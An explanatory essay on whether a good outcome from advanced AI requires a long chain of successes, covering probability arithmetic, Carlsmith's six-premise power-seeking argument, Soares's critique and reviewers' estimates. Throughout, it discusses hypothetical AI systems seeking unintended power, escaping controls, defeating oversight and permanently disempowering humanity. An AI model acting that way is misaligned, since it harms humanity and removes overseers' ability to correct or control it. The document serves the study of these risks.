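# Arguments that a good outcome from advanced AI requires many things to go right

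## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence usually turn on how a catastrophe might come about. One family of arguments starts from the other end and asks what would have to happen for things to turn out well. In its simplest form the argument has three lines:

1. A good outcome from advanced AI needs A and B and C.
2. Each of A, B and C is uncertain.
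3. So a good outcome is unlikely.

The letters stand for whatever each author considers necessary. A common list has five items: researchers learn how to make AI systems do what people intend, governments oversee the technology adequately, no company or state builds something dangerous despite everyone else's caution, nobody uses AI for a catastrophic attack, and the world stays safe afterwards. Each item is a *requirement*, and the whole list is a *chain of required successes*. Authors also differ on what counts as a *good outcome*. Some mean only that AI does not seize power, while others mean a flourishing future that lasts.

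In this simple form, the argument is not valid. Three conditions can each be uncertain, with a 99% chance of holding, and still leave a 97% chance that all of them hold. The third line follows only if the list is long, the individual chances are middling, or one item is very unlikely. The argument is persuasive mostly because of long lists and middling chances, because someone can be moderately hopeful about every item and still get poor overall odds after multiplying.

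### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure it with the test batteries that psychologists use on humans, scored from 0 to 100%. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people. *The Problem*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI, whose staff are among the most pessimistic on the subject, expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be quick. If that is right, the things that must go right have to happen early or quickly.

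*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which includes not seizing power. Since the definition depends on their intentions, a system can be perfectly aligned with a tyrant. This is one reason most lists of requirements include more than alignment.

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems permanently take control of the future from people. The term is narrower than loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI gained it.

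The broadest of these terms is *existential catastrophe*, which Carlsmith (2021) uses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but on most views the term also covers a world in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently hold all the power.

### The familiar argument and its reverse

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example of the more familiar kind of argument, in which catastrophe requires many steps. Carlsmith gave six premises that must all be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He put the probability of that at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later. If any one of the six premises is false, this particular disaster does not happen, and each added step can only make it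 look less likely.

The reverse argument lists requirements for survival, so each added requirement makes survival look less likely. Someone with no firm opinions who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question would calculate a 1.6% chance of catastrophe if given six independent steps to catastrophe, but a 1.6% chance of survival if given six independent requirements for survival. These estimates contradict each other. A list of steps with probabilities can look like analysis even when the result depends mostly on which steps were listed.

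In logic, a claim is *conjunctive* if it is true only when every part is true, and *disjunctive* if the truth of any one part is enough. If survival needs A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them brings disaster. "Survival is conjunctive" and "catastrophe is disjunctive" are therefore the same claim, and writers in this debate use them interchangeably.

The argument took its present form in an exchange about Carlsmith's report. In his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of MIRI objected that breaking catastrophe into steps tends to make its estimated probability too low, and he listed a few things that humanity would need in order to survive. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which Soares posted under the username So8res in July 2022, stated the argument more fully. People kept telling Soares that he seemed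 to regard catastrophe as a narrow outcome that humanity would somehow reach. He answered that the good outcome is the narrow one, because "a lot of things need to go right" and ruin is what happens otherwise. He put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

Others have since made the case with different lists. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori, who works for ControlAI, a group that promotes international coordination on superintelligence, argues that any plan for survival must get past three dangers. A superpower that thinks it is losing the race to superintelligence may go to war to stop its rival. Developers under competitive pressure will make their systems only as safe as they must be to be usable, and such a system may kill everyone. Even if the world avoids both, whoever controls a superintelligence can set up a dictatorship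 that nobody can ever overthrow. Amadori gives no probabilities for these dangers, but argues that each popular plan deals with one and fails to deal with another. A complete technical solution to alignment, for instance, would prevent neither the war nor the dictatorship. Yet Amadori also thinks that international coordination, backed by wide public awareness of the risks, would address all three. If so, the chances of avoiding each danger are hardly independent.

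### Multiplying the chances

Suppose some friends plan a garden party. It will succeed only if the day stays dry, the guests' trains run, and the electricity stays on. Each of these has an 80% chance. If they are *independent*, meaning that news about one gives no information about the others, the chance that all three hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. Three fairly safe bets have become a coin toss. The chance that at least one thing goes wrong and spoils the party, which is the disjunctive side of the same sum, is the remaining 49%.

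Now suppose that storms are what usually stop the trains and cut the power. The three conditions are then not independent, and the calculation needs *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. With a vertical bar for "given", the general rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This product rule always holds, but multiplying the three plain figures works only if the events are independent. If the trains have a 95% chance of running on a dry day, and the power has a 95% chance of staying on when the day is dry and the trains are running, the party's chance is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 72%. The trains and the power can each still have an 80% chance over all days if both fail mostly on rainy days.

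The answer can move further than that in both directions while each condition keeps its 80%:

| How the three conditions are connected | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|
| Failures never fall on the same day | 40% |
| Independent | 51% |
| Each success makes the next likelier (95%) | 72% |
| All three hold or fail together | 80% |

The top row assumes that the three failures never overlap, so their 20% chances add up to trouble on 60% of days. The bottom row gives the highest possible share of successful days. Successful days cannot outnumber dry ones, because every day on which all three conditions hold is a dry day. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule, describe it as perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability, and stress that it holds whether or not the parts are independent.

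The ceiling is important for arguments about AI because it holds however the requirements are connected. If a good outcome requires alignment, and alignment has a 30% chance of success, then a good outcome has at most a 30% chance, however likely the other requirements are. A pessimist who thinks one requirement is very unlikely to be met therefore doesn't need a long list. Adding requirements also doesn't necessarily make a good outcome less likely. If twenty requirements hold or fail together, the chance of meeting them all is the same as the chance of meeting the least likely one.

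People are bad at this kind of reasoning even when the numbers are in front of them. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept their answer at or below the chance of the least likely spinner, and as a group they greatly overestimated the true chance. Some groups judged bare spinners, while others imagined playing a lottery or living near a leaking waste site, and many people misunderstood the rule in every version.

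An earlier experiment by Bar-Hillel shows the same error in people's choice of bets. Most participants would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red, with each marble put back after the draw, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second wins 50%. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, although that bet wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explain both results by *anchoring*: people start from the chance of drawing red once and adjust too little. They suggest that this makes planners too optimistic about projects in which every stage must succeed, and makes people underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems, such as nuclear reactors, that break down if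 any essential part fails.

These findings support the pessimists only if survival is the outcome that requires many steps. In that case, unaided intuition should overestimate the chance that superintelligence arrives safely. Someone who shares Carlsmith's picture can cite the same experiments to show that intuition exaggerates the chance of a six-step catastrophe. The participants also knew the chance of each draw, or could see it on the spinner, and nobody is in that position with AI. They went wrong by judging the whole without multiplying properly. Soares's complaint against Carlsmith concerns a mistake that people make while multiplying, when they give each step a moderate probability and fail to raise the later probabilities to reflect that the earlier steps have happened. People can make that mistake just as easily with a list of required successes as with a list of steps to disaster.

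### Where the argument stands or falls

People disagree about whether each requirement is necessary, how likely each one is to be met, and how much the requirements tend to succeed or fail together, but they don't dispute the arithmetic.

The argument first requires that every item on the list be necessary. The product is the probability that all the items hold, which equals the probability of a good outcome only if there is no other way to get one. Suppose a chain has a 20% chance of holding, and that things would certainly go well if it did. Suppose also that if some item fails, there is still a 25% chance of a good outcome. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%, twice what the chain alone suggests. Carlsmith raised this objection to Soares's short list, saying that the probability that humanity needs every item on it is clearly below 100%. If the list instead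 omits something essential, the product is too high.

Small differences in the individual estimates compound, so two people who roughly agree on each requirement can disagree widely on the total. If five independent requirements each have a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is 59%. At 70% each it is 17%, and at 50% each it is 3%. The estimates also cannot be drawn from past cases, as an insurer's are, because no society has yet been through the arrival of superintelligence. Carlsmith described his own overall estimate as "highly-unstable", and the same caution applies to estimates of survival.

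Which row of the party table applies depends on how the requirements are connected. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, chiefly through the general competence of the people and institutions involved, because a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. This correlation makes the chance of meeting every requirement higher than the product of their separate chances. When requirements conflict, the chance of meeting them all is lower than that product. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that measures against one kind of AI disaster can make another kind worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties may keep them from people who would misuse them, but it also concentrates power. Spreading the models widely, with more openness about how governments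 and laboratories use them, counters that concentration but gives up some protection against misuse.

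## Deciding what counts as a good outcome

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly ruined its future by then. His estimates imply a 78%, 80% or 54% chance of a good outcome, depending on which of these a good outcome has to avoid.

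The 46% is a sum. It consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. A stricter definition of success brings in more ways to fail, and so a longer list of requirements. The usual targets form a rough ladder:

| Target | What it adds to the list |
|---|---|
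| No extinction | Neither an AI system nor anyone using one kills everybody |
| No AI takeover | No AI system seizes power, even one that a reckless actor builds |
| No catastrophe of any cause | No ruinous war or attack, and no permanent dictatorship |
| A lasting safe state | A stable aftermath, in which the danger stays low and does not return |
| A near-best future | Good choices about what to do with the power that AI brings |

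The two lowest rungs overlap, but either can happen without the other. A war could kill everyone without any takeover, and AI systems could take over and let people live. By Christiano's 2023 estimates, about half of takeovers would leave most people alive for at least the first ten years. He still counts those as failures. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, described in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

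### Avoiding a catastrophe or reaching a win condition

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith examined whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity might reach safety. Players of strategy board games think in terms of "win conditions", positions from which they feel confident of winning before the game is over. For AI, the final win would be a future in which aligned systems have made it practically impossible for a misaligned one to upset everything. A halfway position might be one in which the main developers have agreed to slow down, weaker aligned systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the extra time to do a great deal of alignment work.

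Lifland granted that both questions should technically lead to the same answer, but suspected that asking about avoidance lowers people's estimates of the risk, partly because it focuses attention on what one system might do rather than on how many developers must all hold back. Carlsmith replied that the chance of a near-optimal scenario was too broad a subject, since he would have had to consider the misuse of aligned AI, the chance of a mediocre future without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers it, and said his report could perhaps stress this more.

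Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without being close to optimal. This seems right, and it removes much of the disagreement, because Carlsmith's objection applies to a near-best future, while Lifland's argument requires only a lasting safe state. But the two still define success differently. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed, with developers still racing each other, counts as a success in Carlsmith's estimate but has not yet met Lifland's win condition. Anyone who moves from Carlsmith's question to Lifland's should expect a lower chance of success for that reason alone, regardless of how the framing affects people's intuitions.

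### States that are tolerable and stable

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, looks for such safe states in *Stages of Survival*. He argues that the world must end up in one of five conditions:

1. It permanently lacks AGI.
2. Humans keep control of AGI and avoid catastrophe.
3. Humans keep control of AGI and cause a catastrophe themselves.
4. AGI takes control, without catastrophe.
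5. AGI takes control, with catastrophe.

People sort the same future into different boxes. Some people count any loss of human control as a catastrophe, which leaves the fourth box empty, and some would count a world that never gets AGI as one too. Mowshowitz thinks these differences explain more of the disagreement about the probability of doom than people realise.

To count as survival, a state must be tolerable and must be an equilibrium, meaning that the world will stay in it. Many states meet only one of these conditions. If alignment works and many people each control an AGI, life might be very good. But some owners will loosen the controls to gain an advantage, by mistake, or out of sympathy, as when people tried to "free" Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot. Laws won't deter all of them. Unless the technology makes it impossible to free an AGI, somebody must hunt down those that get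 loose or keep them from gaining power. A world in which one group controls every AGI is easier to keep stable, but that group must stop everyone else from building more. A world run by competing AGIs could last indefinitely, but something would have to keep the AGIs from ever taking humans' resources. Mowshowitz concludes that there is a "continuous pull" towards loss of control even after someone solves alignment.

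One reader objected that AGI might not be very powerful. If running the equivalent of one Einstein took half a data centre, the world would look much as it does now and would not clearly fit any of the five boxes. This possibility has become less plausible. Constantin reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that in November 2026 Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

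Whether stability is a separate item on the list depends on what an author means by solving alignment. Carlsmith sets a deliberately modest standard in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers meet it if they have built superintelligent agents, can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, and have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, all without rogue AI having taken over. They don't have to be able to build still more powerful systems safely or keep pace with a rival who takes no precautions, and the solution doesn't have to be permanent. A developer could meet this standard while another developer's rogue AI is already loose and about to take over.

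Carlsmith's standard doesn't require permanent safety, partly because he thinks people who demand it "grip too hard" and try to control the future too much. His more practical reason is that anyone who meets his standard has safe, superintelligent help with whatever remains. He also says that meeting it is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control, so under his definition a stable aftermath has to be a separate requirement. Some people instead use "alignment" to mean that AI will stay safe for good, whoever builds it. Alignment in that sense already covers most of the aftermath, so if they list the aftermath separately and give it another 50%, they halve their estimated chance of success by counting mostly the same requirement twice.

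### How long the outcome has to last

A small annual risk of catastrophe becomes a large cumulative risk over time. If the chance of catastrophe is r in each year, given that the world has survived until then, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of survival is about 90% over a century and 37% over a thousand years.

| Annual risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
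|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The annual risk has to be about ten times smaller to keep the same odds of survival over a period ten times as long. Two people who agree about the danger in any given year can therefore report very different chances of survival if one is thinking of this century and the other of all future centuries.

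Some current estimates are far above those in the table. Constantin reports that Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. According to Wells, Christiano called the risk over the next three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, which works out at about 21% a year. Even at 10% a year, the chance of going two decades without a takeover is 12%. On such estimates, a good outcome requires the risk to fall soon.

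The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* quotes his calculations. If humanity reduced the risk to 1% a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … add up to only 10%, however long the series runs. Ord thinks a steady fall may be easier to achieve than it sounds, since good institutions also protect many later centuries and the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk would also be low enough if it were tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

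The table favours the pessimists because it assumes a known risk of 0.1% every year, when the main uncertainty may be whether the world ever becomes stable. Suppose the aftermath is equally likely to carry no risk or a risk of 0.2% a year for ever. The average risk still starts at 0.1% a year, and the chance of surviving a century is still about 91%. But the chance of surviving a thousand years is 57%, compared with 37% in the table, and it never falls below 50%. Over long periods, the chance of reaching a stable state matters much more than the average annual risk at the start.

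### The near-best future

A future can be safe forever and still fall far short of its potential. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that a near-best future is a narrow target. The essay compares futures with the best one humanity could feasibly achieve if things went exceptionally well. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" one has at least 50%. These percentages are defined using gambles, so a future has 50% of the value if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

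Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, with great freedom, no war, a restored natural world and hardly any animal suffering. They then consider how it could still have serious flaws, which its inhabitants might not notice. It might be far too small, if a galaxy of flourishing people is worth billions of times more than one solar system of them. Its inhabitants might own vast numbers of digital minds, or they might give those minds the vote and soon lose all influence over how society develops. The first settlers in space might claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have.

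One such flaw could remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors. In the essay's toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 3.4%. The model is like a chain of required successes, except that each factor can partly succeed, and its result is just as sensitive to the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. That seems a better reason to distrust the model than to believe the number, since nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent.

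Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that doesn't depend on the toy model. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a mostly-great future needs most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, and a perfect society filling only the Milky Way achieves a 20-billionth of what is possible. A cap on value doesn't make a mostly-great future much easier to reach. If the cap applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If it applies only to what humanity adds, with separate caps for good and bad things, one star system's worth of misery among 10²² can push the total below half. A wide range of futures counts as mostly great only if good and bad things cancel out before the cap applies. Forethought finds that view implausible, partly because one extra happy solar system could then turn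 a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. The survey is thorough, but it covers only moral views on which the value of a whole future can be expressed as a number.

The main reply is that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point themselves in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), then ask whether people will aim at a good outcome. They doubt that most people will come to agree about what is good. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too alien to care about, even after learning them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach the same view.

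They are more hopeful about trade. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who want as much happiness as possible, and both groups would get nearly everything they value. But power might be too concentrated for such deals, and one group could extort another by threatening to create things the other hates. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would have less than 1% of its possible value on average. These arguments have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

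Those percentages are easy to misread as the chance of avoiding disaster. MacAskill, in *Better Futures* (2025), puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than the world today. Someone who defines a good outcome as a near-best future and gives it a 5% chance may still be quite optimistic about all less demanding outcomes, such as survival.

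MacAskill also proposes an intermediate goal, a society he calls *viatopia*, from which people could find their way to a near-best future. Existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, many possible futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. This is close to Lifland's win condition, but it also requires that nobody has yet settled what the future is for.

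## Turning the six-premise risk argument into a list of required successes

Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 gives a probability for each step, so it is a good test of restating a risk argument as a list of required successes. A good outcome here means only that no such catastrophe happens by 2070.

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". The table's labels come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and its probabilities come from Carlsmith's original report. Each probability is conditional on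 all the premises above it being true.

| Premise | What it says about the years to 2070 | Probability | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | Nobody can build them yet |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Other kinds of AI do the job |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Safe systems are not much harder to build |
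| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek unintended power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | No deployed systems do this |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People stop it before then |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future is still good without human control |

The six figures multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith reported this as about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He was uncertain about all of these figures. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

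Carlsmith has since restated the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, for an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad, who dates the restatement to 2025, quotes the same six premises from it in slightly condensed form. Thorstad presents them as separate claims, whereas Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it, which justifies multiplying their probabilities. The argument can also be made with fewer premises. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes much the same case in five claims in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, and an appendix to Carlsmith's report makes it in three.

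### Six ways to escape

The same appendix also restates the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. It gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070 and, if it is possible, a 20% chance that there is no strong incentive to do so. The remaining four ways have chances of 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

These are not six requirements, because humanity needs only one of them. Someone who mistook them for requirements and multiplied them would get a survival chance of 0.04%. The correct calculation adds up what each escape contributes:

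35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%.

The 13%, for example, is 20% of the 65% that remains after the first escape fails. So denying the premises of a conjunctive argument for catastrophe produces a disjunctive argument for survival, with the same total as before.

About half of that 95% comes from cases where APS systems are impossible before 2070 or there is little reason to build them. If someone now accepts that they will be possible by then and that there will be strong incentives to build them, multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. If APS systems are not possible before 2070, the risk may only be delayed, though delay can help a great deal. Soares, who is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, rests most of his hope for survival on having more time than he expects, and would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

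Each escape also protects humanity only from the course of events that Carlsmith describes. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident even if deploying it did not look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his risk estimate for such cases. His figures also leave out the risk from people misusing AI that does what they want, so 95% is not his estimate of the chance that the arrival of advanced AI will go well.

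Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, build their whole estimate out of escapes. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

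Survival here means that for a few thousand years humanity avoids extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity can survive in this sense even if AI systems govern the world, so the figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

If each of the four escapes has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance, and falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues want to make optimists explain how humanity will survive, instead of leaving pessimists to explain how it will die. The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes this as reversing the usual reasoning, because a decision-maker assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks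 for what might save it. That may be a useful discipline, but only one escape has to work, so someone with middling confidence in each still ends up fairly optimistic.

### How one escape becomes many requirements

The argument yields a list of required successes only when one examines what denying a premise involves. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise is that *some* deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways. To deny it, one has to claim that *no* deployed system will do so, whoever built it and however careless its developers were. The premise is therefore false only if every actor able to build such systems avoids causing that damage.

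The escapes differ in how much they depend on what people do. If nobody can build APS systems, everyone is protected, however reckless anyone is. If safe systems turn out to be easy to build, most of the problem is solved for everyone, but each developer must still use the safe method. The escape from disempowerment requires people to contain every serious attempt to take power.

This is why Lifland wanted more attention to the number of developers who must all hold back. He argued that when that number is large, it may be right to give a premise a very high probability, even though it feels overconfident.

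Suppose that ten companies and states can build such systems, and that each has a 95% chance of never releasing one that causes a catastrophe. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, even though the risk from each is only 5%.

Each actor must also keep avoiding disaster as it releases new systems. If the 95% covers only one generation of AI systems, and each actor releases two more with the same risk, there are thirty occasions for disaster instead of ten.

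| Chance of safety on each occasion | 3 occasions | 10 occasions | 30 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

The odds are worse if some actors are more careful than others. With nine actors at 99% and one at 59%, the average is still 95%, but the chance that all ten are safe drops to 54%. The least careful actor then accounts for most of the danger, and improvements by the other nine hardly help. Carlsmith expected the less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow.

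Other features of the calculation make it too pessimistic. Developers who use the same methods will tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the chance that all ten are safe would be 95% again. A dangerous release also might not end in catastrophe. If the 5% is instead the chance of a serious failure, and people contain 60% of serious failures, in line with Carlsmith's disempowerment estimate, each actor has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of the ten does so is then 82%. The number of actors matters much only if their failures are largely independent and the rest of the world can't contain them.

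Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that their escapes would last. Governments and companies would have to keep respecting a ban on AI research, and none of the past reactions to technological accidents that they discuss has shaped a technology for a thousand years. Other escapes may cause their own failure. If powerful AI systems had no interest in people and simply left for space, AI companies would start again and try to build systems they could exploit. If oversight worked well, researchers would use the safety it gave them to build more powerful systems, which might then defeat it. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they are considering failures over thousands of years. Over such a period, each of the four escapes requires a long series of successes, although humanity still needs only one escape to hold at any given time.

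### Which side gets the "and"

Soares thinks the way Carlsmith divides up the question largely determines the answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their overall estimate will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the method. The *multiple-stage fallacy* is the failure to raise the probabilities of later steps when assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Soares's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's bid for the Republican nomination.

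Carlsmith anticipated some of this and included a three-premise version in his appendix. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. This is not much of an independent check, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Nor was Soares reassured by the version that lists escapes. With three escapes, the same habit of moderate doubt drives the chance of survival up towards 7 in 8, and with six it drives it up to 63 in 64. In his view, people who estimate the chance of catastrophe by listing what it requires should also list what survival requires, and then reconcile the two results. He gave an example of the second kind of list, in which humanity reaches 2070 alive only if all of these hold:

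1. It has at least 20 years to prepare.
2. The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy.
3. The research community takes alignment seriously and competently.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these three conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which implies a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said that the figures were not his own and that he only wanted to show what such an argument feels like. The example shows that a person can give moderate answers to a few sensible questions and conclude that humanity will probably die, but it isn't evidence for that conclusion, especially since people might survive without meeting all three conditions.

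His own probabilities for the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which make catastrophe 77% likely. He guessed that he would get a lower result with six premises because he would make the same mistake. He then assigned the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got about 69%. He considers both results too low, partly because some catastrophes don't fit the premises.

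In this small test, adding steps lowered Soares's estimate, as he had predicted, but by only 8 percentage points, whereas someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything would go from 12.5% to 1.6%. Splitting up the question does little harm to the estimates of people who are willing to say 95% or 100% when they believe it, but much more to the estimates of people who avoid such answers because they seem immodest.

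Carlsmith replied that arguments have a kind of "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should capture. Suppose someone predicts that on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so anyone judging it should consider them separately. Other predictions seem to have many parts only because someone has divided them artificially. If several steps depend on one underlying cause, that cause should be its own premise. In the Trump case, a forecaster could ask directly whether he was a very effective campaigner, while allowing that he might win without being one.

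Carlsmith thought that the AI risk argument has at least two real parts, that powerful AI arrives and that people die as a result, and that three is close to the minimum. Soares agreed that some arguments are by nature conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought survival was more properly conjunctive and objected that Carlsmith had treated it as disjunctive.

There was a similar dispute in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post in which Carlsmith first shared the report. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that a 5% chance of disaster is just as confident a prediction as a 95% chance. Christiano answered that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is a specific event, because most events as specific as an AI permanently disempowering humanity never occur. He said people take this one seriously only because of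 a particular argument, which depends on several things being true. But he also accepted that people can underestimate the probability of a conjunction when several steps share a cause, and said that in such cases they should reason about the cause directly.

Christiano's point is also a problem for lists of required successes. "Humanity survives" covers every way of avoiding disaster, including ways that nobody has thought of, so a particular plan can have a low chance of success even if survival is likely. A pessimist therefore needs requirements that apply to survival in general. The number-of-actors requirement comes closer to this than Soares's three conditions do, since in almost any future with many capable developers, each of them must avoid causing a catastrophe that nobody can contain.

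Gregory Lewis, who had used this kind of step-by-step estimate in forecasting, defended it in the same discussion. He suggested that forecasters tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking about each step lowers their estimates. He also warned that listing alternatives can mislead as easily as listing steps, because several routes that each seem "not-too-improbable" can make an outcome seem highly likely. This warning applies equally to lists of ways humanity could fail or escape.

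### What other people made of the same premises

If the six-premise format largely determined the result, people who used it should have ended up with similar totals. They did not. Of the twelve reviewers whose totals Carlsmith collected, half put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 2% or lower, while Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 60%. Five of the reviewers show how far apart they were, with Carlsmith's original figures for comparison:

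| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
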